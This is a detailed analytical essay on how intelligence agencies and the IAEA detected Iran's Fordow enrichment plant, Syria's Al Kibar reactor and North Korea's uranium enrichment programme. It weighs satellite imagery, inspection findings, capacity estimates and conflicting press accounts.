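The official replied that a tunnel at an early stage "could have multiple uses". This is a good argument, because if the three governments had accused Iran in 2007, Iran could have shown inspectors an empty cavern, called it a bunker and moved the project somewhere else. The governments also wanted a case that nobody could refute. President Obama said that he had held the intelligence back to make sure it was right, and most of his listeners would have remembered the false claims about Iraq's weapons.

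The White House also had a diplomatic motive. Iran was deciding whether to negotiate with the United States and five other powers, and by the spring the White House saw the plant as useful leverage once talks began. If Iran stayed away, Obama would reveal the plant at the UN in September. In late July he ordered a joint presentation with the British and French to be ready by then, and also for use if the secret leaked or Iran announced the plant itself. European governments wanted to disclose it at once, according to TIME.

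Because the governments waited to reveal the plant, the IAEA, whose job was to find undeclared plants, learned of this one only when Iran wrote to it. Construction continued in the meantime, and the Americans thought Iran could be enriching uranium there as early as 2010. The governments were watching the site and could have revealed it sooner if work had sped up, which reduced the risk of waiting, but they lost the chance to disclose the plant before Iran did.

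### Five days in September, and the inspection

In a letter to the IAEA on Monday 21 September 2009, Iran said it had decided to build a new pilot plant to enrich uranium up to 5 percent, and that the plant was already under construction. Iran said it would provide further details at an "appropriate" time.

On Tuesday evening IAEA officials in New York told two of Obama's advisers about the letter. Five of his aides argued until the early hours over what to do. On Wednesday Obama told President Medvedev of Russia about the site. On Thursday afternoon, the 24th, American, British and French intelligence officers briefed the IAEA in Vienna. The American talking points date this briefing to Wednesday, but the White House official said it was Thursday when reporters pressed him on the sequence, and his account is more detailed. On Friday the 25th Obama, President Sarkozy of France and Prime Minister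 Brown of Britain announced the discovery at a summit in Pittsburgh. The IAEA asked Iran for access the same day.

The dates in the IAEA's November 2009 report show that Iran declared the plant before the three leaders publicly accused it, though the declaration was too vague for the IAEA to plan an inspection from it. NTI's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)* wrongly says Iran wrote after the leaders spoke.

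Iran agreed on 4 October to let inspectors in, and they spent 26 and 27 October at the plant. They found space for about 3,000 centrifuges in 16 cascades. Mounting pads, pipes, cables and chemical traps were in place but not connected, and there were no centrifuges. Iran said that no uranium had entered the plant, which it expected to start up in 2011.

The inspectors also confirmed that the design matched what the governments had told the IAEA. This is the best public evidence that the agencies had inside knowledge of the project, because they handed over their dossier a month before the visit and more than three weeks before Iran supplied any design information.

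Albright, Pabian and Stricker write in *Summary of Report* that some inspectors were also suspicious of work inside the plant. One hall had piping suited to low-enriched uranium, as Iran had declared. In the other, workers were removing all the cascade piping and cutting away rock to make more room for the equipment that feeds uranium into the centrifuges. Iran said it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed larger ovens to heat the uranium. The inspectors thought this was an odd mistake for a country that had already installed more than 8,000 centrifuges at Natanz.

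They had another explanation. Highly enriched uranium has to be kept in small containers because too much of it in one place can start a chain reaction, so a hall designed to make weapon-grade uranium would need only a small feeding area. Iran would have to enlarge that area before the hall could pass as a civilian plant. Albright and his co-authors find this convincing but concede that not everyone accepts it and that some evidence contradicts it. The IAEA's published report lists cascade pipes among the equipment in place but does not mention workers removing any.

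### What room for 3,000 centrifuges suggested

American officials argued from the plant's size that it could not be for reactor fuel. They compared it with Natanz, which Iran had designed for about 54,000 centrifuges, enough to keep one power reactor at Bushehr supplied. With the same machines, Fordow would have had

3,000 ÷ 54,000 = 1/18

of that capacity, so it would have needed 18 years to make one year's fuel. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group in Washington, estimated 90 years for a standard large reactor.

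For weapons the plant looked much better matched. The White House official said it could make enough for "a bomb or two a year", and the government's written answers said about one. By the National Research Council's figures, one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units if the plant starts from natural uranium. To make that in a year, each machine would have to supply

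5,000 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 1.7 units.

That is a third of what the Council expected from a modest centrifuge, but FAS's *Figuring Out Fordow* calculated that Iran's machines were achieving only 20 to 25 percent of what one might expect. It concluded that Fordow was too small to be of much use even for weapons. FAS suggested that Iran might have meant it as one of several secret plants. ISIS, the research group that had studied Natanz, thought Fordow could produce up to twice as much as FAS calculated, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009).

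Fordow's output would also depend on the uranium fed into its centrifuges. Starting with uranium already enriched to 3 percent would roughly triple the output of weapon-grade material. But Iran's low-enriched uranium was at Natanz, under IAEA seals and cameras. Barzashka and Oelrich pointed out in *Waiting for Answers on Fordo* that the IAEA also kept account of the uranium gas from the conversion plant at Isfahan. To supply Fordow secretly, Iran would have had to make the gas at a second hidden plant or divert material that the IAEA was monitoring.

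Iran said Fordow was a reserve that would let it continue enrichment if Natanz were bombed. This explains the plant's size, since a reserve need not be economical, and its location inside a mountain, since Israel had repeatedly threatened to attack. The explanation fits less well with Iran's description of Fordow as a pilot plant. Crail (2009), in *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*, noted that Iran already had a much smaller pilot plant at Natanz and did not seem to be preparing Fordow for the small test cascades used there. Fordow's size made it very unlikely to be a civilian fuel plant, but the case that it was a weapons plant also rested on its secrecy.

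### When did the work begin?

Iran told the IAEA that its atomic energy organisation received the site in the second half of 2007 and only then began to build. Salehi gave a later date, 2008, according to Porter. American officials insisted that construction began before March 2007 but refused to say when. Iran stopped applying the early-reporting rule, the modified Code 3.1, that month, so an earlier start would be a breach even on Iran's reading of the law. The IAEA thought that Iran was still bound by the rule and in breach whichever date was right.

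Satellite images narrow the range of dates. The IAEA bought commercial images showing construction between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006 onwards. Brannan found no activity in an image from 10 June 2006, but one from mid-June 2007 showed building materials and what may have been a cement store near the tunnels. If both he and the IAEA are right, work resumed in the second half of 2006. This fits statements by several governments to the IAEA that design work on the plant started in 2006. The website of the village of Fordow, after which Iran named the plant, also gave 2006, but Barzashka and Oelrich warned that it put the plant on the wrong side of Qom.

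The images can't show what the earlier tunnels were for. In 2009 Brannan thought that Iran might have dug them for something else and later chosen them from among its military tunnels. Iranian officials argued that the space had not been designed for enrichment, according to a diplomat quoted by Crail. They said this was why each Fordow cascade was to hold about 190 centrifuges instead of the 164 used at Natanz.

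In early 2018 Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents in Tehran. On 30 April its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, displayed a drawing from the archive that showed a tunnel complex. Albright and Pabian (2018), in *It Fits! Qom Site Layout*, laid the drawing over a satellite image the next day and found that it matched the entrances at Fordow.

They and a colleague later studied more of the archive. Albright, Pabian and Stricker (2019), in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, identified Fordow as a project that the documents call Al Ghadir. It belonged to the Amad Plan, Iran's programme of the early 2000s to build five nuclear warheads. A table from the first half of 2002 schedules an enrichment plant to begin in September 2001 and finish in March 2004, and records progress so far as zero percent. A draft agreement transfers the job of enriching uranium from 3 percent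 to over 90 percent from the atomic energy organisation to the defence ministry. One early floor plan fits 18 cascades of about 168 machines into the tunnels:

18 × 168 = 3,024 centrifuges.

If the documents are genuine, Iran was designing cascades for these tunnels years before 2007, and the officials' argument based on the odd cascade size fails.

The dates given for Fordow are well supported. Albright and his co-authors relied on Israeli officials for some of them and for the content of some handwritten pages, and Israel wanted to discredit the nuclear agreement that Iran had signed in 2015. But the IAEA had reported digging in 2002–2004 long before Israel had the archive, and an archive photograph of the support buildings matches the site. The claim that Iran still intended to make weapon-grade uranium there in 2009 is weaker, because the archive does not follow the project beyond 2003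 and the claim relies on the disputed piping. Iran denies that it ever designed Fordow for anything but low-enriched uranium.

The choice of start date changes the detection delay a great deal.

| Start of work | Basis | Delay until spring 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | IAEA's satellite images and the Al Ghadir documents | About seven years |
| Second half of 2006 | IAEA's and Brannan's images taken together | About two and a half years |
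| Second half of 2007 | Iran's letter to the IAEA | About a year and a half |
| 2008 | Salehi, as reported by Porter | Fifteen months at most |

The longest delay is the fairest measure of how long Iran kept the project hidden, because the archive suggests that Iran dug the tunnels for enrichment from the start. Albright and his co-authors believe that Western intelligence knew nothing about Al Ghadir before 2018. But Iran seems to have done little at the site for about two of the seven years, and outsiders can notice very little when a tunnel is dormant.

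The agencies still identified Fordow more than two and a half years before it began operating, which NTI dates to December 2011. If Iran had started the plant in 2010, as the Americans thought possible, the warning margin could have been less than a year.

### Did Iran confess because it had been caught?

American officials said that Iran wrote to the IAEA because it had learned that they were watching the site. They would not say how Iran found out, and their accounts of the timing differed. The New York Times reported that the officials became aware of Iran's discovery in late spring, while the Washington Post reported that it was around early September. *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn't Add Up* (Porter, Global Issues, 2009) notes that a White House official first said "we learned" that Iran knew and later "we believe".

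Porter doubted that American intelligence had discovered an enrichment plant years earlier. The National Intelligence Estimate of November 2007, a joint judgement by the American agencies, said that Iran's covert enrichment work had probably stopped in 2003 and probably "had not been restarted through at least mid-2007". A source told Porter that the unpublished text did not mention a second site either. The American government replied that Fordow did not contradict the estimate. That is defensible, since a country building an enrichment plant is not yet enriching, but analysts who were sure of the plant would surely have mentioned it. Barzashka and Oelrich thought that either the Americans had not been sure what Iran was building or construction began after the estimate. The image from June 2007 makes the later start unlikely. Porter's evidence weakens the claim that the agencies knew the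 purpose "from the very beginning", and supports the view that they identified the plant in 2009. It does not show that they were still unaware of the purpose in September 2009, when they gave the IAEA a design that turned out to be correct.

Porter also quoted the government's question-and-answer paper, where the answer to why Iran had revealed the plant at that time is "We do not know." He concluded that American intelligence was in the dark. That goes too far, because the agencies could have known that Iran had detected the surveillance without knowing how its leaders reached their decision. But the official at the briefing had presented a reasonable guess with too much confidence, since according to the talking points, fear of exposure only "may have" prompted the letter.

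Porter thinks Iran stopped giving the IAEA early notice of new plants because it feared an American attack, and told the agency about Fordow once the danger had eased. Iran did withdraw from the early-notice rule on 29 March 2007, two days after a large American naval exercise began in the Gulf, and an Iranian politician warned that information on nuclear sites could help the Americans. But Crail attributes the withdrawal to new UN sanctions, and Salehi also blamed the Security Council. Porter cites no Iranian witness to support his explanation of why Iran disclosed Fordow in 2009.

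The IAEA's report contains better evidence that the disclosure was voluntary. On 22 September, the day after the Fordow letter, Iran sent the design information that the IAEA had requested in December 2007 for a planned power reactor at Darkhovin. In August, it had begun to allow more access to the reactor at Arak. Iran may have wanted to settle several complaints at once before talks on 1 October, but it may equally have sent the Darkhovin information to make an embarrassing letter look routine.

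Fear of exposure is still the more likely reason. Iran did not plan to start up Fordow until 2011, so the old rule it claimed to be following did not yet require it to report the plant. If the inspectors were right about the second hall, Iran was also still removing evidence a month after its letter, which would be strange if it had freely chosen when to send it. But the American government has never published evidence that Iran knew it had been caught.

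## Why did satellite images not reveal the Syrian reactor at Al Kibar?

Syria's reactor stood in the desert near the Euphrates, in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor, where any imaging satellite could photograph it, unlike Iran's plant at Fordow, which was built inside a mountain. American analysts found the building on satellite images in 2005 or 2006, but Syria had already disguised it as a plain box. The analysts did not know what it was until they received photographs of the inside in the spring of 2007. By then Syria was a few months from being able to start the reactor.

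Most of what the public knows about the American search comes from a briefing that US officials gave reporters seven months after Israel bombed the site. In the transcript, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the unnamed officials describe how the evidence built up but refuse to discuss their sources.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1997 | North Korean and Syrian officials probably begin nuclear cooperation |
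| 2001 | Syria probably starts building the reactor |
| 2003 | American analysts judge that the cooperation is probably nuclear |
| 2005 | New information points them to the Deir ez-Zor region |
| 2005 or 2006 | They find a large unidentified building on satellite images |
| Spring 2007 | Ground photographs show that the building holds a reactor |
| Early August 2007 | Syria finishes the outside of the cooling system |
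| 6 September 2007 | Israel bombs the reactor |
| 10 October 2007 | Syria blows up the ruins |
| 24 April 2008 | The United States discloses what it knows |
| June 2008 | IAEA inspectors visit and take samples |
| May 2011 | The IAEA concludes that the building was "very likely" a reactor |
| September 2026 | The IAEA confirms it, after Syria's new government reports the site where the fuel was hidden and lets inspectors in |

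### From a list of contacts to a building

The search began in 2001, when the United States obtained information about dealings between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrian officials. This helped analysts make sense of older reports, and they concluded that the two countries had probably been cooperating since 1997. The official who gave reporters that date called it an estimate, "not court-of-law evidence".

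By 2003 the analysts thought the cooperation was probably nuclear, mainly because of who was involved. Senior staff from Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, had visited Syria several times before construction began. In 2002 North Korean officials were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria, and North Korea was also looking for a component of a gas-cooled reactor. These procurement leads suggested what kind of project it was, but the analysts did not know where in Syria to look.

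In 2005 analysts received indications that Syrians and North Koreans were working together somewhere around Deir ez-Zor. The province covers about 33,000 of Syria's roughly 185,000 square kilometres, so the area to search was still large. But few people live there, and a big new building far from any town would have stood out. The analysts searched images of the region and found such a building near the Euphrates.

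Michael Hayden, then CIA director, said in a September 2008 speech that the agency had listed the building as a "suspicious target" before it knew what was inside. Jeffrey Lewis reproduced the speech in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008) and wondered whether Syria had made a mistake by involving North Korea. The reactor was an old design, and Syria might have found the same help elsewhere without attracting so much attention. The American chronology gives this idea some support, because all the early clues that officials described involved North Koreans. If Syria had built the reactor alone, analysts might have had no reason to search Deir ez-Zor.

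### A plain box in a canyon

After finding the building, the analysts searched older images for views of it under construction. Images of roofless halls at Natanz had helped an outside research group work out what that Iranian site was for. But the only high-quality images of Al Kibar in the American files showed the building already complete on the outside, looking much as it did when the analysts found it.

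A reactor usually has large, conspicuous systems to power its pumps, provide ventilation and, above all, remove heat. The analysts could see none of these. No power lines ran to the building, and its shape did not suggest a reactor.

Syria disguised the reactor hall. The hall originally had much the same outline as the one at Yongbyon, which American analysts knew well. After completing it, the builders added thin curtain walls and a light false roof that gave it the shape of a box. The building stood in a canyon, and a mound of earth blocked the view of it from the canyon floor.

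Syria had also buried much of what the analysts were looking for. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), a considerable part of the building was below ground, and so was the high-voltage electrical equipment. The cooling water was to go into an underground tank.

Syria could not hide the pipes that ran up the canyon from a pump house on the Euphrates and would fill the tank. From the tank, pumps would push the water through heat exchangers in the reactor building, where it would absorb heat from the carbon dioxide gas that cooled the reactor. A separate pipe would return the warm water to the river, downstream of the pump house.

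Hayden said Syria laid out these pipes in the spring of 2007, and argued that they would soon have revealed the reactor even without the ground photographs. He may be right, since other explanations for the pipes were weak. The site had no fuel tanks or turbines, which an oil-fired power station would need, and no pipes carrying water onwards to users, which a water-treatment or irrigation plant would need. But Hayden was defending his agency's record, and the pipes were easier to interpret once people knew what they were for.

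Even if the pipes had been enough, they appeared very late. Syria finished the outside of the pump house and pipeline in early August, and from then on the analysts expected to see no further sign from above before the reactor started. Infrared sensors could not help until it was running. The IAEA estimated that it would produce about 25 megawatts of heat. By the National Research Council's figures, a 250-megawatt reactor makes about ten bombs' worth of plutonium a year, so on the same basis Al Kibar could have made

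25 ÷ 250 × 10 = 1 bomb's worth a year.

### Matching the photographs to the building

The information that arrived in the spring of 2007 included dozens of photographs, taken with handheld cameras, of the building inside and out at several stages of construction. Some were taken before the false walls went up.

One photograph showed the steel liner of the reactor vessel before workers installed it. A network of small water pipes covered its outside to protect the surrounding concrete from heat and radiation. Another showed the liner in place inside the concrete vessel. A third showed the top of the reactor before workers poured concrete around a grid of vertical tubes, some for control rods and others for loading fuel. The arrangement closely resembled the one at Yongbyon, and the officials said only North Korea had built reactors of this type in the previous 35 years. From photographs and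 other information, the IAEA later estimated that the core had 843 fuel channels.

The analysts had to show that the photographs of the reactor were taken in the building on their satellite images. In one photograph, they traced a crawlspace behind the reactor to a wall with windows, where a ventilation duct went out through one of them. The overhead image showed a duct coming out of the same window. The officials said they had checked the other windows, the doors and the holes in the walls in the same way, and that everything matched. They also used the photographs to build a three-dimensional computer model of the reactor.

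Hayden said the analysts also tested other explanations by listing the evidence against each one. They considered a conventional power station and a water-treatment plant, but a reactor was the hardest explanation to rule out. They then asked whether North Korea might be building the reactor for itself, to replace the one at Yongbyon that it had promised to shut down, but decided that it was for Syria.

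The analysts had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for a decade. At the time of the Israeli attack they had only medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build this reactor, and low confidence that its plutonium was for weapons. The officials explained that they did believe the plutonium was for weapons, since the reactor had no equipment for producing electricity and was a poor choice for research. The rating was low because they had found no other parts of a weapons programme, such as a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued the same day, said the administration had "good reason to believe" the reactor was not for peaceful purposes and did not mention a low rating in that passage.

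### Where the photographs came from

When a reporter asked whether another country had supplied the photographs, an official said only that "we acquired the photos". Hayden said a report from a foreign partner had first identified the building as a reactor. He did not name the partner, but press accounts agree that it was Israel.

According to these accounts, Israeli intelligence began its search after failing to notice Libya's purchases from the Khan network, which became public when Libya gave up its nuclear programme in late 2003. It reviewed everything it had on nuclear trade in the region to see whether it had missed another customer.

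Journalists disagree about how Israel obtained the photographs. Der Spiegel reported in 2009 that agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, put spyware on a laptop that a Syrian official left in a London hotel room in late 2006. David Makovsky wrote in the New Yorker in 2012 that Mossad agents entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, head of Syria's atomic energy commission, in March 2007 and copied files from his computer. Both accounts rest largely on anonymous sources. The Vienna account fits better with Hayden's statement that a group of his officers started working overtime on the reactor in April 2007, though Israel could have carried out both operations.

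In both versions, the photographs came from a Syrian official's computer in Europe. Syria had worked hard to hide the reactor from above, but an official who knew about it apparently carried pictures of it abroad, so Israel did not need to get anyone into the building.

Israel admitted bombing the reactor only in March 2018, which revived an argument about its intelligence services. Prime Minister Netanyahu praised them and the armed forces for preventing Syria from acquiring a nuclear capability. Tamir Pardo, who had led Mossad from 2011 to 2016, called the affair an intelligence failure because Israel had failed for years to notice that Syria, a neighbour it watched closely, was building a reactor.

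The dates support Pardo's view. If Syria began construction in 2001, the reactor went undetected for about six years. It may have been discovered only four or five months before it could have started, because American officials thought it could have started at any time after early August 2007, although they expected weeks or months of testing first. Once the reactor was running, bombing it would have risked spreading radioactive material along the Euphrates. Israel acted quickly after it had the photographs, but it would still have faced that risk if Syria had finished the reactor sooner.

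### The bombing and the clean-up

The American government considered combining diplomacy with a threat of force to make Syria dismantle the reactor. Israel regarded the reactor as a threat to its existence and decided to attack. The administration said Israel had neither asked for nor received American approval. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building early on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel.

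Both governments then kept quiet. The Americans feared that if they confirmed the attack, President Bashar al-Assad would feel obliged to retaliate, which could start a wider war. That autumn they officially told only 22 members of Congress and nobody else outside the government. The first public explanation came from leaks by American and Israeli officials, according to NTI. In October, ISIS, the research group that had studied Natanz, published satellite photographs and cautiously supported the idea that the building had been a reactor.

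Syria was already removing the evidence. Workers covered the exposed reactor vessel with tarpaulins, did much of the work at night, and opened holes in the building, probably to take out heavy equipment. On 10 October they blew up what was left.

The explosion exposed more of the reactor, because it brought down the lighter parts of the building but left the heavily reinforced concrete standing. American analysts could now see the reactor vessel from above, along with the shielded rooms for the heat exchangers and what was probably a pool for spent fuel. The officials said these were where they had placed them in their computer model. By the end of October Syria had covered the remains with earth, and it later put up a light metal building on top.

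The concrete was important evidence because it did not depend on where the ground photographs had come from. But the American government chose which images to show and presented the match only afterwards. The IAEA examined images of the bombed building from two member states and also bought its own radar image. The radar image was less detailed, but what it showed agreed with the others.

### What the IAEA could prove by 2011

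The IAEA had no chance to inspect the reactor before Israel destroyed it. In its 2011 report, the agency said it regretted that nobody had given it the information in time and that Israel had used force before the agency could establish the facts. Inspectors reached the site in June 2008, nine months after the attack. Syria then refused them further access for years.

The June samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said they came from the Israeli missiles, but the IAEA thought this unlikely because of the particles' shape and distribution across the site. The samples also contained graphite, which this type of reactor uses to slow neutrons, but the grains were too small for the laboratory to tell whether the graphite was pure enough for use in a reactor. The samples linked the site to nuclear work but did not prove that it had held a reactor.

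The plumbing was stronger evidence of a reactor. Syria said the building was a missile facility and that the river pumps served a civilian water-treatment plant about five kilometres away. But before the bombing, the pumps were connected to the building, not to the treatment plant. After the attack, Syria removed parts of the return pipe and connected the pumps to the plant. The pumps could move enough water to cool a 25-megawatt reactor, far more than a missile building would need.

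Syria also said that the area had too little electricity for a reactor. Inspectors saw all the river pumps running in June 2008, and the pumps alone used a significant fraction of the power such a reactor would need.

Another clue was that between 2002 and 2006 Syria's atomic energy commission bought large quantities of barite, a heavy mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as filtering acid. The commission stopped the remaining deliveries after the bombing. The IAEA concluded only that it could not exclude a nuclear use.

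In May 2011 the IAEA judged that the building was "very likely" a reactor and that Syria should have declared it under its safeguards agreement and Code 3.1. Two weeks later the agency's board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council.

### The case against a reactor

Many people doubted the story at first, with good reason. Until April 2008 it rested mostly on anonymous leaks, and American intelligence had been badly wrong about Iraq five years earlier. NTI names Joseph Cirincione, an American nuclear weapons specialist, among the early doubters. When newspapers reported that the U.S. government would show pictures of a reactor vessel, Lewis wrote "Well, finally, some evidence" in Arms Control Wonk's *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008).

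Foreign analysts would have inferred from anti-aircraft guns that the building at Al Kibar was valuable, just as the CIA noticed the anti-aircraft battery that Iran installed at Fordow. Assad used the lack of guns to argue that Al Kibar was not a nuclear site, asking a Qatari newspaper whether it was logical to leave such a site without them in an open place visible to satellites (Associated Press, 2008).

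Yousry Abushady, a former IAEA specialist in this type of reactor, later argued that the building was too low to house one and had no cooling tower. The IAEA had answered both points in 2011. Much of the building was underground, and some known reactors of this type operate without cooling towers, as Al Kibar could by using water from the river.

Reporters at the American briefing raised two better objections. One asked where Syria would get the uranium for its fuel, and the officials had nothing they could share. Another asked where it would reprocess the fuel. An official said there was no reprocessing plant near Al Kibar and agreed that the project made no sense without one. These unexplained gaps did not outweigh the photographs.

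The case for North Korea's role was also weaker than the case for the reactor. A reporter pointed out that the design resembled Calder Hall, a British reactor of the 1950s that other countries had long been able to study, so a resemblance to Yongbyon could just mean that both countries had copied the British. The officials had other evidence, including a photograph of the head of Yongbyon's fuel factory with the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. A Syrian licence plate on the car behind them suggested that they had met in Syria. The officials also had information about a cargo from North Korea that probably went to Al Kibar in 2006, but they showed no photographs of North Koreans at the reactor itself.

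### The fuel behind the walls

Evidence of the missing fuel emerged only after Assad lost power in December 2024. Earlier that year, his government had let the IAEA take samples at three locations that the agency thought were connected to Al Kibar. At one of them, the IAEA found many particles of processed natural uranium, some consistent with the conversion of uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide (Arms Control Association, 2025). The new government agreed in June 2025 to give inspectors unrestricted access.

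On 17 July 2026 it wrote to the IAEA about a site that the agency had not known contained nuclear material. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, went there with inspectors in August. He said they had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach what Assad's government had hidden (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

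The inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Zappei (2026), in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*, reports that 55 tonnes were in fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste. The IAEA established that Syria had made the fuel itself in an undeclared plant. It also linked another location to "planned reprocessing activities", according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). These findings largely answer the questions reporters raised in 2008, although the reprocessing was described only as planned, and a plan is far short of a working plant.

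Excavation at Al Kibar uncovered cooling equipment that the IAEA judged consistent with a reactor. Grossi said the reactor had been almost complete and only the fuel remained to be loaded, which supports the American estimate that Syria was close to starting it.

Press accounts differ on how certain the IAEA now is that Al Kibar was a reactor. According to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026), the agency confirmed that a reactor was under construction. According to *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026), it confirmed its earlier finding of "very likely". The first account is closer to the IAEA passages that other reporters quote, which list a "nuclear reactor under construction" among the facilities Syria had failed to report.

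Syria hid the fuel much more successfully than the reactor. Inspectors did not see the fuel until almost 19 years after the bombing, and only because the country's new rulers told them where it was. Israel may have found it earlier. Israeli officials told Axios (2026) that they had been watching "Site 99", where Assad's government had stored nuclear material from the Al Kibar project, for two years. An American official told Axios that the material there included yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore. If this was the site that Syria reported in July, the description given to Axios left out the most important item, the finished fuel.

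The IAEA's board declared on 9 September 2026 that Syria was no longer in breach. Grossi said that this type of reactor was very efficient at producing material for weapons, but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged". ISIS responded that the IAEA's findings still left out the full scope of the reactor and reprocessing project and Syria's cooperation with North Korea. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) reports that Grossi said he had no mandate for the moment to investigate the North Korean connection further.

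## How did North Korea's enrichment programme become known by 2010?

American analysts had evidence from the late 1990s that North Korea was trying to enrich uranium, but they did not identify an enrichment plant there until November 2010, when North Korea showed one to three visiting Americans. This was almost the reverse of their problem in Syria, where they found a building but did not know what it was for.

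### Centrifuges from Pakistan, tubes from Russia and Germany

Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor and related plants at Yongbyon, where it had been making plutonium. In return, it was to get fuel oil and two power reactors built by an international consortium. A secret enrichment plant would let North Korea keep working towards a bomb while inspectors watched the frozen reactor.

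The first clues were purchases. South Korea told Washington in about 2000 that North Korea was buying parts for enrichment, according to The New York Times' *U.S. Concludes N. Korea Has More Nuclear Sites* (2010). Robert Einhorn, a former head of nonproliferation at the State Department, said the first American information came slightly earlier, at the end of the 1990s, but was "sketchy" on whether North Korea had an active programme (Arms Control Today, *Doubts Rise on North Korea's Uranium-Enrichment Program*, 2007).

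Around 2000, the Khan network gave North Korea about two dozen centrifuges that it could copy. They were of two Pakistani types: the P-1, which has an aluminium rotor, and the P-2, which has a steel rotor that can spin much faster and so enriches more. Khan also supplied software and trained North Korean specialists at his own laboratories, according to Hecker (2010) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. This is good evidence that North Korea had an enrichment programme, but not that it had the thousand or so centrifuges needed for a bomb a year.

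The case for a large plant depended mainly on aluminium tubes suitable for the outer casings of P-2 centrifuges. In the early 2000s North Korea tried to buy thousands of these tubes from Germany and Russia. It obtained 150 tons from a Russian trader, and authorities blocked another shipment of 22 tons in April 2003, according to Hui Zhang's *Assessing North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

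American estimates of the programme grew quickly in 2002. In June, a joint estimate by the intelligence agencies contained a few comments about a research project. In July the agencies learned that North Korea had sharply increased its purchases, and by September they had concluded that it had "embarked on a production program". In November the CIA told Congress, without giving a location, that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade.

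### The accusation, and the retreat from it

In early October 2002 James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, told North Korean officials that the United States knew about their enrichment programme. American officials said afterwards that the North Koreans had admitted to the programme, but North Korea denied both the programme and the admission. *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant* (Albright, 2007) reports that a former senior American official later said the admission was less clear in the transcript than in the version people repeated. Nobody has reported that the North Koreans admitted to building a large plant.

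The accusation about the suspected plant helped to end a freeze on plutonium production that inspectors had been able to check. The United States persuaded the consortium to stop the oil deliveries. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, restarted its reactor and said it had extracted plutonium from the old fuel.

In *Did North Korea Cheat?*, the journalist Selig Harrison argued that the Bush administration had presented a worst case as fact and blurred the difference between weapon-grade uranium and reactor fuel. The National Interest's *U.S. Failures in North Korea* suggests how the worst case got into the estimate. Technical experts apparently expected a plant by the end of the decade, but when others asked whether North Korea could have one sooner, they were told "mid-decade".

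Albright accepted that North Korea had a small enrichment programme, but disputed that the tubes showed it was building a large one. He pointed out that this kind of aluminium tube was easy to buy, and that a country building thousands of centrifuges would also need many parts that were harder to get. Nobody had found evidence of large purchases of those parts. North Korea might have stored the tubes, bought them for another country, or started to build a plant and then given up. At least one European intelligence agency originally believed that the tubes were for somebody else. Albright also noted that the CIA had made its estimate while it was misreading Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes.

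A few days after his paper appeared, American officials publicly backed away from their earlier claims. Joseph DeTrani, who coordinated intelligence on North Korea, said in March 2007 that the agencies still had high confidence that North Korea had tried to acquire an enrichment capability in the past, but only "at least moderate confidence" that it was still trying. Christopher Hill, the chief American negotiator, said that North Korea had bought parts but that he did not know how far it had got. Neither denied that the programme had existed, but officials were now less sure how large it was or whether it was continuing. With no plant to examine, they had little prospect of settling either question.

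### Uranium on the tubes and on the paperwork

In late 2007, during nuclear talks with the United States and four other countries, North Korea tried to clear itself of suspicion by giving the Americans samples of its aluminium tubing. It said the tubes were for a conventional artillery weapon, according to Fox News' *North Korean Tubes Found to Be Contaminated With Uranium Traces*. American experts who saw the tubes confirmed that North Korea had not used them in centrifuges. But American scientists also found traces of enriched uranium on the metal, as Kessler reported in *Uranium found on North Korean tubes*.

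In May 2008 North Korea handed over 18,000 pages of records from its reactor so that the Americans could check how much plutonium it had made. These pages, too, carried fresh traces of highly enriched uranium, according to Christian Today's *New doubts seen on N.Korean nuclear plan*.

The particles could have come from a North Korean plant, but they could also have come from Pakistan on Khan's second-hand centrifuges, as Iran said of the particles at Natanz. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought it could rule out Pakistan because one particle was only about three and a half years old. That age would mean someone had enriched it in 2004, years after the Pakistani machines arrived. Energy Department analysts replied that this particle was an outlier and the traces could still be Pakistani.

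The Energy Department had the better argument. Uranium-234 decays into thorium-230, so the proportion of thorium in a particle indicates its age. In three and a half years, only about one uranium-234 atom in 100,000 decays, so a speck of dust contains very little thorium to measure. In Arms Control Wonk's *NORK HEU 3 1/2 Years Old?* (2009), Jeffrey Lewis quoted an international panel of experts who thought that dating small particles this young would be "extremely difficult or even impossible". They wanted at least one particle three micrometres across, or several smaller ones. The size of the DIA's particle is not public.

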